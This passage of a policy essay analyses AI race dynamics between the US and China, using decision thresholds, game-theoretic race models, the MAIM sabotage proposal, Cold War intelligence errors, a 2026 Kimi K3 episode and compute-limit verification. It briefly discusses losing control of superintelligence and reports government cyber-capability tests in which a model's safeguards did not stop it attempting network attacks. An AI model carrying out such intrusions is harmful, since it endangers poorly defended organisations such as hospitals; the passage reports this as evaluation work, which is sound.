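If p is the probability of being behind, keeping the same pace has an expected cost of pL, and speeding up has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The government should speed up when the first is larger, which happens when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A government that is 95% sure of its lead should then speed up anyway.

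Now suppose it estimates that it leads by six months, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed. The chance that it is actually behind depends on the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of being behind | If L = 20C (threshold 4.8%) | If L = 2C (threshold 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.1% | Keep pace | Keep pace |
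| 4 months | 7% | Speed up | Keep pace |
| 6 months | 16% | Speed up | Keep pace |
| 12 months | 31% | Speed up | Keep pace |

With L at 20C, the choice changes when the standard deviation passes about 3.6 months. Two governments with the same best guess of a six-month lead could make opposite choices because one has better intelligence than the other.

The rival would speed up as well. If it correctly estimates that it is six months behind, also with a standard deviation of six months, it sees an 84% chance of being behind. Both countries would then race even though both had estimated the gap correctly.

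Uncertainty has this effect only because being overtaken is so much worse than needless effort. If L is only twice C, the government keeps its pace in every row of the table. If C is larger than L, no amount of uncertainty would make it speed up, because a country whose best guess is that it leads never puts its chance of being behind above 50%. The size of L therefore matters as much as the size of the error. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that came second, which implies a fairly small L. People who expect AGI to bring lasting dominance would put L far above 20C.

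Most published estimates of the Chinese lag in released models fall between four and eight months, which suggests an error of about two months and, by this rule, no reason for alarm. But those estimates leave out secret projects, and a normal distribution makes large surprises very unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has a secret project, and a 50% chance that such a project would be ahead. The chance of being behind then rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, just over the threshold, although the estimate for released models hasn't changed. A government that worries about secret projects may therefore gain little from better benchmarks.

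### What acceleration costs

The rule assumes that speeding up costs only C, always prevents the rival from winning, and adds no danger of its own. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the racers' own beliefs to challenge the last assumption. The case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, assumes that it could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, a country that lost control of its own superintelligence would also be in mortal danger. The first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only if the AI's capabilities grew extremely fast, and that is when Katzke and Futerman think losing control is most likely.

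These objections fit easily into the rule. Let q be the chance that speeding up works when the country is behind, r the extra chance of a disaster that it creates, and D the cost of that disaster. The government should now speed up only if

$$pqL > (1-p)C + rD$$

The thresholds below assume that L is 20 times C and that a disaster would be exactly as bad as being overtaken.

| What speeding up does | Chance of being behind needed to justify it |
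|---|---|
| Always works and adds no risk | 4.8% |
| Works half the time | 9.1% |
| Always works but adds a 5% risk of disaster | 9.5% |
| Works half the time and adds a 5% risk of disaster | 18.2% |

In the last row, the government with a 16% chance of being behind should keep its pace. The numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly small risk of disaster can reverse the decision. A government that assumes the worst about its rival's strength and the best about its own safety will speed up too often.

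Some evidence suggests that competition makes AI development less careful. Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test them. Brundage grants that this is partly because companies had become better at testing, but he doesn't think that explains all of the change, because companies were still releasing models with faults that they knew about or could easily have found.

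Racing can also provoke an attack. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might judge a limited strike on American data centres less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk: the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can still win. The third means that uncertainty can make an attack less likely, which the simple rule doesn't account for. A country that believes it may be ahead has more reason to race, but less reason to start a war to stop its rival.

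Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, both racing 2, and being the only one to hold back 1. Restraint is the better choice if the other country is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If being the only one to hold back is worth −16 instead of 1, a country needs to be about 95% sure that the other will hold back. So two governments that would rather stop may keep racing if neither can check what the other is doing.

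### Would better information calm a race?

Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger lies in a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks faster, more visible development would leave them less room for miscalculation. Brundage considers speed dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners.

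A simple mathematical model suggests that visibility can be dangerous too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a range starting at zero, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

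A team's own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
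|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the middle column, the risk rises as the teams know more. A team that knows nothing has a 50% chance of winning. If it cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by about 5 percentage points. But it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of races it was going to win anyway. That loss would roughly cancel the gain, so the team has no reason to reduce its safety.

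A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, it sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. The more capable team always wins, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. The chance that both have a capability of 0.4 or less is only 4%.

When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose one team is ahead by 0.2. If it chose a safety level of 0.3, its rival could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1. The leader therefore chooses a level no higher than 0.2, which means at least an 80% risk of disaster. Two random capabilities are within 0.2 of each other 19% of the time, so winners take this much risk almost five times as often as when each team knows only its own capability.

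The right-hand column reverses that result. Even the most capable team possible takes only two-thirds of full precautions there if it can't see its rival, but it would take all of them if it could see that the rival was far behind. Public information can therefore be safer when enmity is low and the race depends more on taking risks than on skill, and Armstrong and colleagues don't claim that knowing more about a rival always increases the danger.

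### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but add luck. Two countries again trade safety for performance, but the better performer no longer wins every time. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, the chance that country 1 wins is

$$P = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

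Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

The difference matters most when two countries are evenly matched. If one of them cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100% in the earlier model. At m = 6 it rises only to 65%. At m = 1 it rises to 52%, and hardly anyone would accept an extra 10% risk of disaster for a gain of two percentage points.

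Publishing both countries' capabilities therefore reduces competition if they turn out to be far apart, because the laggard sees that cutting corners won't help it, but leads them to cut corners to win if they turn out to be close. With capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the second effect is larger only when m is above 6. Below that, the race is safer if each country knows the other's capability than if it knows only its own. At the extreme where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give about 49% whether or not each country knows the other's capability, so openness adds very little risk there.

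Both papers find that a race is safest when countries don't even know their own capability, although no real laboratory could arrange that. Both also find that hostility makes a race more dangerous. They differ on what happens when bitter rivals learn each other's capabilities, but only because they give luck different roles.

Which model fits AI better depends on how AGI arrives. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and new fields, and high near the end or when a new technology is an improved version of an old one. If AGI requires only a larger training run with known methods, the developer with more chips will probably finish first, and decisiveness is high. If it requires an unpredictable discovery, decisiveness is lower. Governments would most want to know each other's position near the end of the race, when that knowledge could also do the most harm.

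It may also matter whether the loser can cause a disaster. A second-placed laboratory could still lose control of a dangerous model, so Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of the race in which the loser's precautions count too. Each country then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. When neither country knows its own capability, safety falls by up to 45% if both countries' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9.

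A large gap doesn't always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a moderately hostile or weak laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a larger gap makes a race between bitter enemies riskier.

All these models leave out the main reason for wanting better information, which is to make agreements possible. In the first two, each country chooses its level of safety without bargaining, and can't promise to be careful if its rival is careful too. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could do more good if countries could make such agreements. Without such agreements, a government that measured the gap perfectly and found a six-month lead could relax, but one that found itself level with its rival would have strong reason to speed up.

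### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that fears losing the race could try to stop its rival instead of outrunning it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence before it succeeded. They might start with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens an attack before the other side finishes its project, rather than retaliation after a nuclear attack.

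In the decision rule, this threat counts against speeding up, because a country that expects its rivals to wreck an all-out effort has less reason to begin one. But the threat works only if states can tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI development and act in time to stop it.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can judge each other's progress in AI. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress because a new algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because it comes too quickly or happens in one of many laboratories spread across several sites. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its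 secrets, so monitoring could itself start a crisis.

Arnold describes two errors the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new design and do nothing. If each side knows that the other might attack on weak evidence, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily because security at Western laboratories is lax, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. Under the decision rule, the country that knows less about its rival is more likely to assume the worst.

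Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, so it is better for them to have agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and ways to verify what the other is doing. They also suggest a specific warning sign, AI systems carrying out AI research entirely on their own, which they call "intelligence recursion". Some critics fear that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and other states seem unwilling to test the threshold.

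They are right that MAIM didn't create the observability problem. But a policy of sabotage makes errors more serious, because a wrong estimate can now lead to an attack instead of a wasted research budget. Their warning sign is also hard to see from outside, because AI may take over research gradually. Even METR, with staff working inside Anthropic, could measure the company's acceleration only roughly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage would stop a rival's progress.

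Talks and verification would help reduce this uncertainty, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend. They expect the threat of sabotage to push reluctant states towards accepting inspections. That is plausible, but the most dangerous period would come before inspections began, when states could threaten sabotage but did not yet have the information inspections would provide.

### How many alarms would be true?

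Even a good warning system would produce mostly false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose that 2% of the projects an intelligence agency examines are real bids. The agency detects 90% of these, but also raises a false alarm for 5% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bid | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ordinary project | 49 | 931 | 980 |
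| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are true. If the government attacked after every alarm, nearly three-quarters of its targets would be ordinary projects. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since a project that raises none has only a 0.2% chance of being a real bid.

A government that understood these figures might still attack. By the same reasoning, attacking on a 27% chance makes sense if missing a real bid would be more than 2.7 times as bad as attacking an ordinary project. Anyone who expects a rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence would put the ratio far higher. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that some forms of attack, unlike conventional war, would do very little harm to the attacker. A government that thought it could carry out a cyberattack at little loss to itself and without being identified would need even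 less evidence to act.

Catching more real bids would barely make the agency's alarms more reliable. If it caught every one, 29% of its alarms would be true instead of 27%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share from 27% to 79%. Evidence that a suspicious project is harmless is therefore more useful here than another way to spot suspicious projects, but much of that evidence is available only if the rival is willing to provide it.

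The agency could also wait for a second warning. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, two alarms would mean an 87% chance of a real bid. But warnings about AI projects often share a cause. In Arnold's example, the new cloud service could show up in customs records as a large purchase of chips and in satellite images as a new data centre, so the second alarm would add almost nothing.

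## Did leaders assume the worst when they could not measure a rival?

Historians can now check some estimates of rival nuclear programmes against what the rivals actually had. American governments made large errors in both directions. The most famous error came in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building a big lead in long-range missiles.

### The missile gap

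The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, in August 1957, and launched the satellite Sputnik with the same type of rocket that October. In December, American intelligence agencies predicted in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958, the agencies thought the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

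These estimates were mostly calculations of what Soviet factories could produce in an all-out effort. U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the country and found no deployed missiles, which could mean that there were few or that the planes had missed them. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

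By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 |
| Actual number at the Plesetsk base | 4 |

Budgets may explain why some agencies' forecasts were higher than others. The Air Force ran America's ICBMs and bombers and could cite a large Soviet force as a reason to buy more, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. But even the lowest forecast was about 12 times too high, so most of the error must have had some other cause. All the agencies lacked photographs and assumed that the Soviets were hurrying to deploy missiles. In fact, the Soviets had decided not to deploy the bulky R-7 in large numbers and were waiting for a better missile.

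In August 1960, the first successful Corona spy satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. After another year of photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25 on 21 September 1961. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50.

President Eisenhower did not assume the worst. He sped up missile programmes after Sputnik, but he rejected much of what the Gaither committee, an alarmed advisory panel, recommended, including building fallout shelters across the country. The U-2 photographs supported his scepticism, but he couldn't publish them, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961, while the intelligence was still unsettled, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris missile submarines and twice the production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs.

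That October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States had dozens of ICBMs, 96 missiles on six Polaris submarines and about 600 heavy bombers. The missile gap favoured the Americans. They kept building anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States, unsure of Soviet plans, had prepared for a much larger Soviet force than the one that appeared. With better information, he said, it would not have needed such a large arsenal. This is a fairly clear admission that the United States assumed the worst. But according to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House staff thought 450 Minuteman missiles would be enough, and McNamara agreed but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress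 and survive politically. If that is right, the last 500 missiles had more to do with Congress than with uncertainty about the Soviets.

### The German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was better founded, at least at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Germany controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a heavy-water plant in Norway, and it still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. In August 1943 Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, senior physicists at Los Alamos, warned that Germany might have enough material for many bombs by the end of the year. But the German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the work had shrunk to small reactor experiments.

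The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers, which showed that Germany had no bomb and no working reactor. In April 1945 the mission reached the last German reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had contained too little uranium and heavy water to sustain a chain reaction.

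The finding did not slow the Manhattan Project. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the Germans had no bomb programme to beat. Goudsmit recalls in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) that he told an officer how wonderful it was that America would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

By then the project had cost well over a billion dollars, and the United States was still at war with Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge in 1942. The Manhattan Project had other purposes by 1944, so removing the German threat changed very little. The decision rule for speeding up does not account for this because it treats a programme as a response to one rival.

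### Estimates that were too low

On 20 September 1949, CIA analysts repeated their view that the Soviet Union would complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviets had tested one on 29 August. An American weather plane had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, but the news had evidently not reached the analysts.

They had underestimated Soviet industry and uranium supplies, and they didn't know how much Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had told Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki, so an estimate of how long the Soviets would need to invent a bomb on their own was a poor guide to when they would have one.

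The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that underestimates were common in the 1960s too. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, published by American defence secretaries since 1962, with the numbers the Soviets later deployed. The high end of the forecast range exceeded the actual number in only nine cases. McNamara had said in 1965 that the Soviets were no longer trying to match America's missile numbers, but by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

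Wohlstetter showed that American officials did not always exaggerate, but the sample starts just after the missile gap and so omits the biggest exaggeration. A 1989 CIA review found that forecasts made between 1974 and 1986 had overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their forces. Estimates were therefore too high during the missile gap, too low in Wohlstetter's sample, and too high again from 1974. Analysts may have been correcting for their previous error each time, though three periods are not much evidence.

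In the missile-gap forecasts of 1958, the agencies also estimated what the Soviets could build. From about 1960 they tried to predict what the Soviets probably would build, which is more sensible but relies on guessing a rival's intentions. An agency that wrongly guesses a rival will be satisfied with a small force will forecast too low.

Agency interests explain which agency gave the highest estimate better than they explain whether the estimates as a whole were too high or too low. The Air Force gave the highest estimate in 1960 and again in 1961. But the CIA had no obvious budgetary reason in 1949 to expect a late Soviet bomb, and published missile forecasts in the 1960s were usually too low, even though the military services had good reason to prefer high ones.

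### Kimi K3: the first week

In all these cases the Americans were estimating weapons they couldn't examine, but in July 2026 they faced a rival's product that anyone with an internet connection could use.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and promised to publish the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) by 27 July. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot conceded that K3's overall performance "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 beat K3 on 22 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's table. Moonshot wrote that K3 had performed "competitively" with Fable 5 on only one test, which involved speeding up the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips.

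Gordon (2026) omitted that qualification in a Fortune article from the same day, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, and presented the remark as a claim about the whole model.

K3 also ranked first for front-end coding on the voting site Arena, where its predecessor had ranked 18th. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* lists K3 at 1,679 points, Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. By the chess formula, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters would prefer its work about 57% of the time. On Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and finished ahead of the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios cautioned that K3 had been available for only a few hours and that early benchmarks might overstate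 how reliably it worked.

Other coverage was less careful. Axios announced in a headline that China had erased America's lead, and began the article, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." A week and a half later, the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) described American companies as scrambling to catch up.

K3 arrived earlier than many people had expected. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among those who had thought a Chinese model wouldn't come close to the best American ones for another six months. On 17 July, shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, Nvidia 1.2%, and SoftBank, which investors treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, 9%. Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, fell the most, losing almost 30%, so investors were worried about competition from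 Moonshot in particular as well as about the American lead. A sell-off in chip shares had also begun before K3 came out.

David Sacks, an investor, adviser to President Trump and former White House "AI czar", called Kimi K3's results "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he blamed bans on new data centres and proposals for the government to approve models before release, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race."

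### Accusations and a measurement

On 22 July Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only in June. He also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. He gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates made it possible, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

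At Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks are enough for distillation would cost $200,000, so cost would not have been an obstacle. A late round of training on Fable's answers therefore seems possible, but Moonshot could hardly have built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in the few weeks since Fable's release. Moonshot says changes to the model's design, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that depended on American models.

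Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted as further evidence that K3 often says it is Claude and that its language resembles Fable's. This is suggestive, but a developer could also collect Claude's answers from the web, where they are widespread, without any attack. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, instead attributed much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

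The first official measurement came on 23 July, a week after the release and a day after the accusations. UK AISI and CAISI examined only K3's hacking ability.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% on average |
| Browser-engine flaws turned into a full attack, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
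| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The average of 76% comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The differences are large, but the testers called them preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only a few tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

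The results were reassuring about the American lead, but they could also be read as a warning about K3 itself. K3 had completed the network attack once, which the testers took as a sign that it could break into small, poorly defended company systems by itself if given initial access. Four days later, anyone could download it. It makes little difference to a hospital with weak security that an American model would have succeeded more often.

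### What Washington did

Several of the proposed responses predated K3. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would bar them from obtaining American technology without a licence. Other officials had drafted security warnings and supply-chain rules against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that opponents of regulation inside the administration blocked all of these plans, and that K3 revived them.

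Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose conduct amounted to theft. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had obtained advanced American chips, but that talks about listing Moonshot were still preliminary. At the same time, the White House defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that distinguishing these from theft would let the government punish Chinese companies without taking cheap models away from American ones.

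American businesses lobbied hard against a ban. A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that losing access to foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence". By 24 July Sacks had said that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the United States would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

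### How the gap looked from China

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and stressed how small the gap was. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it pointed to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. It also said that some Chinese models were already world-leading, giving front-end coding as an example of success, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

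A short interval is weak evidence against copying, because copying can shorten the interval. The ministry's stronger point was that Washington had published no proof.

Chinese developers have often been more cautious than their government about China's progress in AI. Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two best American models. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had said the overall gap might be widening. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. By that standard, matching a benchmark score a few weeks after the Americans would not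 count as catching up.

### The earlier shock from DeepSeek

American officials had faced a similar situation in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 cast doubt on that estimate. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, compared with 1.2% after K3.

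DeepSeek's narrow claim about cost spread in the same way. The company put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million, and many people took this as the cost of the whole project. Sacks said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Amodei wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and argued that the United States should tighten its chip controls, which Anthropic already supported.

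The market reaction was much smaller the second time, perhaps because investors had learned from R1 that a good Chinese model doesn't necessarily reduce demand for chips. The political reaction was larger, with officials threatening sanctions within a week in 2026, when in 2025 they had mostly talked about competing harder.

### Choosing a measure

| Who | What they said about the gap | What they wanted |
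|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, June 2026 | America leads by six to nine months | No strict AI regulator |
| David Sacks, 17 July | K3 is at or near the frontier | No approval of models before release |
| David Sacks, by 24 July | America will keep winning | No unnecessary rules |
| China's Commerce Ministry | The interval is extremely short | No sanctions |
| Chris McGuire, 31 July | China is six to eight months behind | Cut China off from American computing power |

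The June figure is from Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, and McGuire's is from an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Sacks described the American lead in three ways within about two months and drew the same conclusion each time. This could be honest, since someone who thinks regulation slows American companies can oppose it whether the lead is one month or nine. But it means a better estimate of the gap would not have changed the recommendation. The Entity List proposal was similar, since officials had discussed it a year before K3 existed.

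The press came closest to assuming the worst when it treated first place in one kind of coding as the end of the American lead. Officials responded mainly by threatening China's supply of chips and model outputs, a policy that suggests they thought the United States was still ahead. Nobody in the administration publicly argued that China might secretly have a much stronger model, which would be the closest equivalent of the missile gap. The record covers only public statements, and officials may have been more frightened in private. Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, was unusually frank about the uncertainty in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026): "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

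Later tests supported those who had stayed calm. In December the British institute still put Moonshot about four months behind in hacking. In September the China scholar Samm Sacks still called the overall gap "narrow and fragile" in Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The United States needed four years and a new kind of satellite to correct its missile gap estimate, but only a week to test some of the claims about K3, because Moonshot was selling the model.

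## Could rivals agree to measure each other?

Governments can't test a rival's unreleased models or secret projects the way they tested Kimi K3. They have to learn about these through spies or with the rival's cooperation. Rivals have cooperated over weapons before, but mostly to check that each was keeping to a limit. Checking a limit takes different information from finding out who is ahead, and usually less of it.

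### Checking a limit without ranking the rivals

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Inspectors could check this by finding every large group of chips and working out the most computing each could have done on a single job. They wouldn't need to see the models, the training data or any test scores. Now suppose a laboratory in each country trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but one laboratory's methods are six times as efficient. Both countries have kept the agreement, but one is a year ahead in research, based on the central estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year.

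| Question | What an inspector has to find out | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone trained a model above the limit? | Where the large groups of chips are, and the largest job each has run | The model, its training data and its test scores |
| Has a laboratory cut its AI research as promised? | How it divides its computing time | What the research found |
| Whose best model is more capable? | Test results for each side's best model, released or not | How the developers trained it |
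| Who will be ahead next year? | Chips, methods, staff and the pace of research | Very little |

New START's inspectors likewise counted warheads without learning who would win a war.

A verified limit can reduce the pressure to race even if nobody learns who is ahead. In the earlier example of a government with a six-month lead, a 10% chance of a secret rival project was just enough to justify speeding up. If inspections cut that chance to 2%, the government's chance of being behind would fall from 5.1% to 1.1%, and it could continue at its current pace.

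Negotiators do need to know something about capability when they choose a compute limit, because the limit prevents a dangerous capability only while that capability needs more compute than the limit allows. Anthropic has already trained leading models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But each government could learn how much compute a given capability takes by testing its own country's models, without access to the other side's.

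### What inspectors could take home

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman try to explain why two states seldom negotiate the outcome of an arms race in advance, even though doing so would save the cost of the weapons. They think the main obstacle is monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state.

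Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. To prove it had given up its banned weapons, it had to open sites belonging to the forces that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American aircraft bombed several such sites.

A simple calculation shows how the trade-off can rule out a deal. Let d be the chance that inspections catch a violation. A state gains G from cheating successfully and loses K if inspectors catch it, so cheating doesn't pay when dK is larger than (1 − d)G. The inspected state also gives up secrets. Suppose it would lose S if inspectors saw everything, the loss grows in proportion to d, and the agreement is worth B. The state then accepts inspections only if dS is smaller than B. A deal needs a level of inspection that satisfies both conditions:

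$$\frac{G}{G+K} < d < \frac{B}{S}$$

If G and K are both 20, B is 30 and S is 40, inspections must catch more than 50% of violations but no more than 75%. If S, the value of the secrets, rises to 80, the upper limit drops to 37.5%, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

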